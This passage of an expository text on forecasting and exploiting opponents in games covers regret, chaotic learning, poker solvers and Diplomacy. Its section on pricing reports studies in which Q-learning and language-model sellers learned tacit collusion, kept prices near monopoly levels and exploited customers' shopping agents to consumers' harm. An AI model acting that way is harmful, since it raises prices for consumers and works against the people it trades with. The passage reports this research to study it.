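A planner that keeps a list of possible opponents should include some that adapt to the planner. Suppose a planner in rock-paper-scissors gives a 90% probability to an opponent that plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. It gives the other 10% to an adaptive opponent that counters the planner's most common move. The planner starts by playing paper, and the opponent plays scissors three times in a row. The adaptive opponent would always do this, and the other would do it only once in 64 times, so the probability of an adaptive opponent rises from 10% to about 88%. The planner has lost three rounds but can now switch to rock. Without the adaptive candidate on its list, it would have kept playing paper and losing.

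No realistic list contains every possible opponent, so the planner should also include one that moves at random. This ensures that no sequence of moves has zero probability. If the random candidate's probability keeps rising, either the opponent is random or its strategy isn't on the list.

The planner should also keep testing replies that it has rejected. An opponent that punished an offer last month may accept it now, and a planner that never repeats the offer won't find out. It can test less often as failures accumulate, choose times when little is at stake, and record each reply's expected and actual payoff. Some tests are too dangerous to repeat, however. The theories of Garrabrant and Oesterheld describe what happens in the long run, which a planner that can be ruined by a single mistake may not reach.

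Before acting on a forecast, the planner can check whether it would still hold if the opponent anticipated the planner's reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a planner that expects rock plays paper, but an opponent that anticipates paper plays scissors. Any forecast of a single move fails this check, while a forecast that the opponent will play each move with equal probability passes. A forecast that fails is safe to use only against an opponent that can't anticipate the planner. The planner can test for that by running the opponent with and without access to the planner's past moves and comparing the opponent's choices.

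A forecast can pass the check and still be false. When two delivery robots meet in a corridor, "it will keep to its left" and "it will keep to its right" both pass, because each robot's best response is to keep to its own left if the other keeps left, and to its own right if the other keeps right. To choose between the two forecasts, the planner has to watch what the other robot does.

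## Forecasting groups of agents that learn

Many agents learn by repeating actions that have worked well and dropping those that have worked badly, without trying to predict what the others will do. Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players get close to an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, but these simpler learners may never settle into stable behavior, because each keeps adjusting to the others' changes.

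### Learning in matching pennies

Suppose Rowena and Colin play matching pennies for 1 point a round, and Rowena wins when the coins match. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. Each player learns by keeping a running total for heads and another for tails. After every round, the player adds to each total what that side of the coin would have earned on average, given the other player's current probability of heads. The player then chooses heads or tails by the logit formula from quantal response, with the running totals in place of payoffs and λ = 1.

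If Colin shows heads with probability *y*, heads earns Rowena 2*y* − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2*y*, so each round her total for heads gains 4*y* − 2 on her total for tails. Suppose she starts at 50% heads and he starts at 60%. After round 1, her total for heads is 0.4 ahead, so in round 2 she shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.4</sup>), or 60%. Colin stays at 60% in round 2 because she was equally likely to show heads or tails in round 1, which made them equally good for him. Her shift towards heads in round 2 makes tails better for him, so he drops to 50% heads in round 3.

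| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena's chance of heads | 50% | 60% | 69% | 69% | 52% | 23% | 7% | 4% | 12% | 45% |
| Colin's chance of heads | 60% | 60% | 50% | 32% | 18% | 17% | 37% | 76% | 95% | 99% |

Rowena keeps moving towards the coin Colin favours, and he keeps moving away from the one she favours. By round 10 she is back near 50%, but he is at 99% instead of 60%, so the swings are getting wider.

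The outcome depends on the details of the rule. If λ is 0.1 and both players forget 1% of their totals each round, small swings die out and both players settle at 50%. But Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning process meeting a minimal set of conditions converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

### What low regret guarantees

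Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best fixed action in hindsight. Some learning rules keep average regret low whatever the opponents do. Rowena and Colin's rule is one of them if λ is small enough and the totals start equal. With *N* actions, *T* rounds and payoffs that span a range *R*, a suitable λ keeps average regret below

*R* √(ln *N* / 2*T*)

In matching pennies, *R* is 2, so λ should be about 0.012 for a game of 10,000 rounds. Average regret is then at most 0.012 points a round.

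This guarantee constrains how often each combination of actions occurs over a long game. If no player has any regret, these frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player could earn more on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept playing according to the distribution. If regret is small, the condition holds approximately.

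When both players in a two-player zero-sum game have low regret, each player's average mix of actions is close to an equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies, for example, such players show heads about half the time over a long game, even if their play cycles. A forecast of 50% heads will be right about the average but can be badly wrong about the next round.

In other games, even the averages can differ from Nash equilibrium. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors that pays 1 for a win and nothing for a tie or a loss. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks every move a third of the time and earns 1/3. If the players instead fall into a pattern that never produces a tie and makes the other six combinations equally common, each earns 1/2. Their moves are then far from independent, but neither player has any regret, because a fixed move would have won only a third of the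 time.

Low regret rules out some behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating in the current round, so a player with average regret below 0.01 cooperates in fewer than 1% of rounds. But the standard has a weakness. Regret takes the opponent's past moves as given, ignoring how the opponent would have responded if the player had behaved differently. A low-regret player therefore misses the gains from cooperating with tit-for-tat.

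### How often learning fails to settle

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) tested whether cycling is typical of games with many possible moves. They generated two-player games with 50 moves for each player and payoffs drawn at random from a normal distribution. One parameter set how directly the players' interests conflicted, from zero-sum games to games in which the players' payoffs were unrelated. The players used the same rule as Rowena and Colin, with λ = 0.01 and a forgetting rate that varied between simulations.

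How often play failed to settle depended on the payoffs and the players' memory. Play tended to settle in games close to zero-sum when the players forgot quickly. When payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, the strategies usually either repeated a cycle or moved chaotically, with tiny differences in starting point growing until two runs had little in common. In the most irregular example, a move would briefly be very likely and then almost impossible for a long time, with a probability as low as 10<sup>−72</sup>.

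For a given kind of game, stability depended mainly on the forgetting rate divided by λ. The pooled estimate of this ratio from experiments with people was about 0.03, low enough for chaos in some games. But those experiments used games with only a few moves, and the estimates varied a lot between games. Galla and Farmer therefore cautiously conclude that real learning may well operate in or near the chaotic region.

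An observer can still forecast some of the play that doesn't settle. If the play follows a cycle or a simple form of chaos, the observer can find earlier moments that resemble the present and see what came next. This fails in more complex cases, where many independent quantities change at once and no record of reasonable length contains a close enough match. Some runs also stayed irregular for a long time and then suddenly settled, so play that has been irregular so far may not stay that way.

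Larger groups are harder to forecast. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis beyond two players and finds that complex behaviour becomes more likely with more players. This behaviour takes the form of cycles or chaos when the players' interests conflict. If their interests align, play can settle on many different outcomes, and the forecaster has to work out which one.

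Faster learning can also make a group of agents less predictable. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two equally large groups, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. Their behaviour converges when both groups learn slowly, but becomes unstable or chaotic when both learning rates rise in proportion.

### Sellers that learn to charge more

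Many online sellers let software set their prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a study that found over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing by 2015. To see what such software might learn, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, whose products are similar but not identical and cost 1 per unit to make. The table shows a seller's profit per period if there are 100 potential customers.

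| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 |
| Undercutting the rival | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 |
| Undercut by the rival | 1.92 | 1.66 | 20 |

The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The firms face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more when they both charge 1.92 than when they both charge 1.47, but at 1.92 each could earn more in the current period by undercutting the other.

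Each seller uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. In every period, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the two prices from the previous period. Each seller has 15 possible prices, so there are 225 situations.
2. It finds its estimates of the long-run profit from charging each price in that situation. It stores 3,375 estimates in all.
3. It charges the price with the highest estimate or, sometimes, a random price. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price falls from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.
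4. It sees its profit and the rival's new price, then updates the one estimate it used. The new value is 85% of the old one, plus 15% of the sum of the profit and 0.95 times the highest estimate in the new situation.

Suppose the old estimate was 600, the profit is 32 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 620. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603. Nothing in the program refers to collusion, and the sellers can communicate only through their prices.

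Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning rule and stopped a session once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π<sup>N</sup>) / (π<sup>M</sup> − π<sup>N</sup>)

where π is the average profit per seller, π<sup>N</sup> is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and π<sup>M</sup> is the profit at the monopoly price. Δ is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they act like a monopolist. It was between 70% and 90% across all the settings and 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

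A forecast based on the one-shot equilibrium is wrong here, but high prices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose both sellers use grim trigger, with 1.92 as the cooperative price and 1.47 as the punishment, and each period counts for 95% as much as the one before. Charging 1.92 throughout earns each seller a discounted total of 33.75/0.05 = 675. Undercutting earns 41 once and 22.3 in every later period, for a discounted total of about 465, so neither seller gains by undercutting. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts, without any agreement.

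Low-regret learners couldn't settle at this price. Against a rival that always charged 1.92, a seller would have earned about 7 more per period by charging 1.66, so each seller would have large regret. Q-learning sellers can stay at this price because their estimates include what happens after a price cut.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

High prices alone don't show that sellers have learned to punish price cuts. A seller may have estimated the profit from a low price when its rival was choosing prices at random. If it stops experimenting, it may never discover that the low price has become profitable. William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt described how "collusion by mistake" can arise when pricing systems estimate demand without accounting for competitors. In earlier experiments by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning firms restricted output even more when they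 had no memory and placed no weight on future profits, so the threat of punishment couldn't have deterred them.

Calvano and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. After small cuts, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the original prices. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it by 3% to 4%.

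They also calculated the true best response to each seller's final strategy. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both sellers were playing a best response along the path that prices followed, and the average loss from not playing one was only 0.2% across all sessions. When the sellers had no memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. These results are strong evidence that the sellers were not overlooking an easy gain.

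The gain fell to 16% as the sellers put less weight on future profits, then rose slightly as they reduced that weight further. Calvano and colleagues think the rise came from imperfect learning, because reducing the weight also made the programs update faster, which can disrupt learning. Other parts of the learner's design also matter. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programming Q-learning sellers to take into account that lower prices increase sales can change the outcome substantially.

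The objection about speed is harder to answer. At a typical setting, the sellers took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not completely. A forecaster therefore needs to know which rivals a program has trained against, as well as how it learns.

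### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write plans for its next turn. Each agent's prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit but didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had reliably found the best price when it was the only seller, so incompetence is a less likely explanation for the results.

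The experiments compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, while the other included the statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium. The first prompt produced profits close to the monopoly level, and the second produced an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55%. A forecaster who knew the model and the market but not the wording of the prompt would have missed much of this difference.

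To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The written plans therefore influence prices, but the effects are small next to the monopoly markup of 0.92. The intervention also erased the agent's other notes, which could account for part of the change.

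The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.01 after its competitor's price fell by 0.10, and the response faded over several periods. At that rate, cutting from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period would gain the seller about 7 and later cost it only about 2.5. This rough calculation uses an average response, and the agents may react more strongly to large cuts. But it suggests that the agents were more cautious about undercutting than their competitor's behaviour justified, so their high prices may not be an equilibrium even of the repeated game.

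Newer models also set high prices in later tests. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%, well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result but far above the competitive level. Their follow-up work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

The wording of a prompt can also push prices below the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two GPT-5-mini agents told to be patient charged 57% more than the competitive benchmark, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt also told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, they charged 1.04, or 29% below the benchmark. Those figures imply a benchmark of 1.47, the same as in Calvano's market. If costs and demand were also the same, each agent earned about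 2 per 100 potential customers and could have earned almost 8 by raising its own price to 1.33. The equilibrium forecast was therefore too low without the instruction to avoid collusion and too high with it.

### Markets with agents on both sides

In these pricing experiments, a fixed formula represents the customers. Real customers may also use agents, which can search, bargain and make mistakes. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces an open-source simulated market, developed at Microsoft, for studying this case. Agents for consumers and businesses find each other, ask questions, negotiate and complete transactions. Researchers can measure how much each side gains and how easy the agents are to manipulate. A forecaster can change the buyers' agents in such a market while keeping the sellers the same.

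Adding buyers creates new ways for learners to affect each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. These strategies reinforced each other and harmed consumers, although the platforms and sellers had no agreement. A simulation that included only the sellers would not have shown this effect.

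Sellers can also divide up a market instead of raising the price of a single product. *Institutional AI* sets out to replicate a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly. Collusion may be easier when agents can communicate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models used other channels to collude.

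These are all simulations with simplified products and customers, so their prices are poor estimates of real market prices. The simulations are better evidence about which details a forecast depends on, such as the prompt, the memory and the mix of agents.

### How to forecast a group of learners

1. **Copy the actual learning rules.** Record what each agent observes, how long it remembers it, how it experiments and when its developers retrain it. If the agent is a language model, let the copy keep any notes it writes for its next turn.
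2. **Include the planner.** The other agents will adapt to whatever it does, so simulate each plan it is considering instead of adding its reply afterwards.
3. **Vary what is uncertain.** Run the simulation many times with different starting points, random seeds, learning rates, prompt wordings and combinations of agents. Pair trained agents with rivals they haven't met.
4. **Stop at the real deadline.** If the planner cares about the next 300 periods, what happens after a million is irrelevant.
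5. **Sort the runs.** Separate those that settle from those that cycle or remain irregular. Start some pairs of runs from almost the same point and note when they separate, because forecasts of individual moves are unreliable beyond that time.
6. **Test the settled runs.** Force one agent to change its action for a period, then see how the others respond and whether the change pays. A price that survives only because nobody has tried undercutting could collapse when a new seller arrives.
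7. **Report a range.** For each date the planner cares about, give the median and the range that contains, say, 80% of the runs. If half the runs end near the competitive price and half near the monopoly price, report both groups, because their average describes neither.

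## Choosing a reply with limited computation

A planner with a forecast of its opponent's play can ignore the forecast and play an equilibrium strategy, play a best response to the forecast, or do something in between. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, but it may win little from an opponent's mistakes. A best response wins the most if the forecast is right and can lose badly if it is wrong. In a large game, the planner can't compute either reply exactly before it has to move, so it must also decide how far ahead to look and when to stop computing.

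### How sure the planner needs to be

Suppose the planner believes that it faces the earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent, who plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round if the belief is right, but if it is wrong, the opponent could be playing scissors every time, and the planner would lose 1 a round. Let *q* be the probability that the belief is right, and suppose that a wrong belief means this worst case. Always playing paper then earns an average of

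0.25*q* − (1 − *q*) = 1.25*q* − 1

Choosing each move a third of the time earns 0, so always playing paper is better only if *q* is above 80%.

The planner can also make a smaller bet on its belief. If it chooses randomly and equally among the three moves 90% of the time and plays paper the other 10%, it gains 0.025 and its expected loss is at most 0.1. It still needs to be 80% sure of its belief, because the gain and the loss are both a tenth as large. It does better to play paper more often by reducing only how often it plays scissors, the worst move against an opponent who favours rock.

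| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the belief is right | Worst loss if it is wrong | Confidence needed to beat equal mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.025 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 33%, 43%, 23% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 1 | 80% |

The third strategy gets two-thirds of the possible gain with one-third of the risk. Switching from it to always playing paper gains another 0.08 but risks another 0.67, so the switch is worthwhile only if the planner is more than 89% sure.

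These thresholds depend on what the opponent does when the planner's belief is wrong. If the only other possibility is an opponent who plays scissors half the time, always playing paper against that opponent loses 0.25 on average, instead of 1 in the worst case, and the planner needs to be only 50% sure of its belief. The planner should assume the worst case when the opponent can predict its moves.

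### Restricted Nash response

In a larger game, the planner needs a systematic way to find strategies like the third one in the table. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the planner's model of its behavior with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. The planner's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is a restricted Nash response. At *p* = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

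*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original, one of which is chosen at random. Only the opponent knows which copy they are playing, so the planner has to find one strategy that does well in both.

Let *G* be what the response gains against the model, compared with the equilibrium payoff. Let *E* be its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, compared with what that opponent gets in equilibrium. In the modified game, the planner gains *pG* − (1 − *p*)*E* on average. This can't be negative, because an equilibrium strategy would guarantee at least 0, so

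*E* ≤ *G* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The planner never risks more than it stands to gain at *p* = 0.5, but may risk up to four times what it stands to gain at *p* = 0.8. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it plays all three moves equally often when *p* is below 2/3, rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time when *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when *p* is above 8/9.

Johanson and colleagues also prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted response does. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Bowling had proposed searching directly for strategies with this property, but the calculation was too slow even for games of moderate size. Computing a restricted response takes about as much work as computing an equilibrium.

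They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10<sup>18</sup> possible states. To make the calculation feasible, they treated similar hands as identical, which left about 6 billion states. They built models of seven poker programs by watching each one play, typically for 5 million hands. They then computed an approximate best response and a restricted response to each model, choosing *p* so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100.

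The table compares them with a near-equilibrium program for four of the models. The first figure is the average winnings against the modelled program. The second is the average against the other seven programs in the test, calculated from the published match results. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

| Modelled program | Best response | Restricted response | Near-equilibrium |
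|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |

The best responses lost to most programs they weren't designed for, including some very weak ones. The restricted responses won on average even when the model was wrong, though less than the near-equilibrium program did.

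The best reply depends on how large the opponent's weakness is as well as how confident the planner is in its model. Suppose that if the model is wrong, the planner faces one of the other seven programs at random. Against S1399, the full best response wins only 6 more than the restricted one if the model is right and 80 less if it is wrong, so the planner would have to be 93% sure of the model to prefer the full best response. A60 plays so badly that the full best response is better once the planner is about 23% sure. But this calculation leaves out opponents that try to exploit the planner, which are the reason for limiting exploitability.

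A planner may also have several models and not know which one fits. In another test, Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm responses to four programs and let it choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. It then played two programs by other developers, which none of the models described. The algorithm won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it chose among restricted responses, but it did poorly when it chose among best responses.

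### Risking only what the opponent gives away

A restricted response accepts some expected loss in the worst case. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard for repeated zero-sum games, requiring the planner to expect at least the equilibrium amount over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. The planner can still exploit a weakness, but it can risk only what the opponent has already given away.

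Suppose rock-paper-scissors also let a player pass, which always gives the other player 1 point. If the opponent passes, the planner gains a point that didn't depend on luck. The planner can then play paper for one round, because even if it loses, its expected total is no lower than 0.

A planner can't safely risk points it won by luck. Suppose it mixes equally among rock, paper and scissors in the first round, then plays paper in the second if it won the first and mixes equally again otherwise. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing. A third of the time, the planner wins and then loses, for a total of 0. A third of the time it ties the first round and averages a total of 0, and a third of the time it loses the first round and averages a total of −1. Its expected total is −1/3, so the plan isn't safe.

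In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, equal mixing earns exactly 0 on average against every move, so the planner gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes. A planner that insists on this kind of safety therefore can't exploit the opponent who favours rock. It has to accept some risk to gain any of the 0.25.

The standard also assumes that the planner starts from an exact equilibrium strategy, which it may be unable to compute. *Safe Opponent Exploitation for Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) adapts the guarantee to approximate equilibria by requiring the planner to do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it started with.

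In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) limit their agent's expected loss per hand to a fixed amount. The agent looks for actions that the opponent clearly takes more or less often than an equilibrium player would, and computes restricted responses to those differences. Before using a strategy, it calculates the exploitability of each complete candidate and discards any that exceeds the limit. A wrong model of the opponent can make the agent miss a gain, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit.

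They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with six cards and two betting rounds, against 24 scripted opponents. It gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for strong evidence and then exploits the opponent fully. That rule never started exploiting the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. Another agent used the same model but mixed an equilibrium strategy with a full best response, and its exploitability was 13.6 times the budget. The 10% paper strategy has the same defect on a smaller scale, because mixing in a best response also adds a share of that response's worst-case loss.

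The budget applies to each hand, so the permitted loss grows with the length of the match. A budget of 0.15 chips a hand permits a loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. The check also requires a game small enough to compute a best response exactly. In short matches of a larger version of Leduc, the agent often saw too few hands to confirm any weakness in its opponent, so it kept playing its equilibrium strategy.

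### Learning to exploit in advance

An agent can also do most of its computing before it meets the opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a neural network that reads the record of past hands against the current opponent and chooses the next action, without building a separate model of the opponent or solving a game. The network trained against strong versions of itself, a varied set of earlier versions, and scripted opponents with obvious faults, such as raising almost every time. Training for Leduc took 12 hours on one graphics processor.

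The table gives its average winnings per hand, in units of the standard bet. The last column gives the results for the same network when the researchers hid the past hands from it.

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Without past hands |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
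| Kuhn poker, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, about half the winnings came from adapting to the opponent, and the network did as well against new opponents as against those from training. In Kuhn poker, an even simpler game with three cards, it won much less against new opponents. Many of the new opponents were variations on the training styles, so the test is weak evidence of how the network would handle unfamiliar kinds of mistake.

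Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent nearly breaks even against an equilibrium player, but this is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every round to an opponent who plays scissors. The scripted opponents also didn't adapt to the agent. A planner facing an opponent that might set a trap would need to measure the agent's exploitability, or switch to an equilibrium strategy once its losses passed a limit.

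### Looking only part of the way ahead

Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of each position they reach. This works because both players can see the whole board, so the value of a position under good play doesn't depend on how the players got there. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the value can depend on earlier play.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the risk of assuming a fixed reply from the opponent. They use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Suppose the planner chooses first but keeps its move hidden, and looks only one step ahead. If it assumes the opponent will play the equilibrium mix, every move has a value of 0. Always playing rock then looks as good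 as the equilibrium mix, but an opponent who noticed would play paper every time.

All three moves are worth 0 only against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, and the opponent has a reason to play it only if the planner does too. The planner therefore needs a separate value for each way the opponent might continue.

| Planner's hidden move | Opponent continues with rock | With paper | With scissors |
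|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In depth-limited solving, the opponent chooses one of these continuations at the cut-off. It must make the same choice in all situations it can't tell apart, so here it can't react to the planner's hidden move. The planner then looks for the mix of moves whose lowest average payoff among the three columns is as high as possible, and finds the correct 40%, 40% and 20%.

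The list of continuations has to be good enough. If the planner left scissors out of the opponent's continuations, it would play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, and expect to win an average of at least 0.4 a round. Against an opponent who played scissors, it would lose an average of 1.6 a round.

Brown and colleagues prove that the method gives part of a Nash equilibrium if the opponent has enough continuations to choose from. In poker, fewer than about ten usually worked well. The opponent chooses separately at each cut-off point, so ten continuations at 100 points give it 10<sup>100</sup> combinations. The researchers made some continuations by taking a rough equilibrium strategy and making it fold, call or raise more often. They found others by repeatedly computing a best response to the planner's current strategy and adding it to the list.

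Their program, Modicum, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet up to all their chips. It needed 700 core-hours of preparation and about 20 seconds a hand on an ordinary four-core computer. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. Its opponents were two former competition winners, Baby Tartanian8, which had used about 2 million core-hours, and Slumbot, which had used about 250,000. The table gives Modicum's results in thousandths of the standard opening bet per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

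| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| No computing during play | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| One value at each cut-off | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Several values at each cut-off | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Computing during play accounted for most of Modicum's improvement against Baby Tartanian8, but Modicum beat the two programs only when it allowed for different continuations. The method still has to start from a rough equilibrium strategy for the whole game, which may be hard to find in games with more players or less conflict between them.

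A planner can combine a depth limit with an opponent model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) does this with a version of restricted Nash response. In Leduc with *p* = 0.5, the exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, but it could exceed the gain when the opponent was close to optimal. A planner facing a strong opponent therefore has less reason to depart from its equilibrium strategy.

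### When to stop computing

More computation can improve a reply, but it takes time and may cost money. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a rule for deciding whether a further computation is worthwhile. The planner compares what it expects to earn from the action it would choose after computing with what it expects from its current choice, and subtracts the cost:

value of computing = E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a* | result)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*)] − cost

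Here *U*(*a*) is the payoff from action *a*, and *U*(*a* | result) is the planner's estimate of that payoff after seeing the result. The planner should continue only while this value is positive.

Suppose the planner is 80% sure that its opponent plays rock half the time, and thinks that if it's wrong, the opponent plays scissors half the time. Paper earns 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. Its average of 0.15 is the best of the three moves. If analyzing past games would show which case is true, the planner could play paper in the first and rock in the second, and earn 0.25 in both. The analysis would therefore add 0.1 points a round, not counting the computation it uses. It is hardly worth doing for a single round, but over 200 rounds it would add 20 points.

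By contrast, finding out whether the opponent plays rock 50% or 60% of the time would not help if the other two moves are equally likely, because paper is the best reply in both cases. A planner should refine its forecast only where doing so might change its action.

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald therefore suggest judging each step as if the planner had to act immediately afterwards, but this can make the planner stop too soon. Suppose the planner in the example can only look up the opponent's past moves one at a time. If the first is scissors, its confidence falls from 80% to 67%, at which point paper and rock are equally good. No single move can make another reply better than paper, so looking up one move seems to have no value. But if the first two moves were both scissors, its confidence would fall to 50% and rock would be the better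 reply. The planner can avoid this mistake by also considering small batches of computations.

### Games that also need cooperation

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff against every opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, playing safe can mean a much lower payoff against some opponents. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defecting guarantees at least 10 points but earns only 14 against tit-for-tat. A planner that cooperates until the opponent defects, and defects in the last round regardless, earns 32 against tit-for-tat and is still guaranteed 9. It gives up 1 guaranteed point for a possible gain of 18. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* gives a method for making such trade-offs in one-shot games, based on the planner's confidence in its prediction and how much risk it will accept.

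The board game Diplomacy is a harder case. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at the same time. A player almost always needs help from others to win. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why self-play isn't enough here in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself can settle on conventions that no person uses, just as two delivery robots can learn to keep left in a building where everyone else keeps right. More computation doesn't fix this, because the agent's conventions work well with its copies. An earlier self-play agent called DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game badly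 with anyone except copies of itself.

To keep an agent close to human conventions, the researchers first train a network to imitate recorded human games. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that it gives to action *a*. The agent then chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

*u*(π) − *w* × KL(π, τ), where KL(π, τ) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]

The first term is its expected payoff given what the others do. The second is a penalty for departing from human play, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *w* sets how heavy the penalty is. If the others' play is fixed, the solution is

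π(*a*) = τ(*a*)e<sup>*u*(*a*)/*w*</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> τ(*b*)e<sup>*u*(*b*)/*w*</sup>

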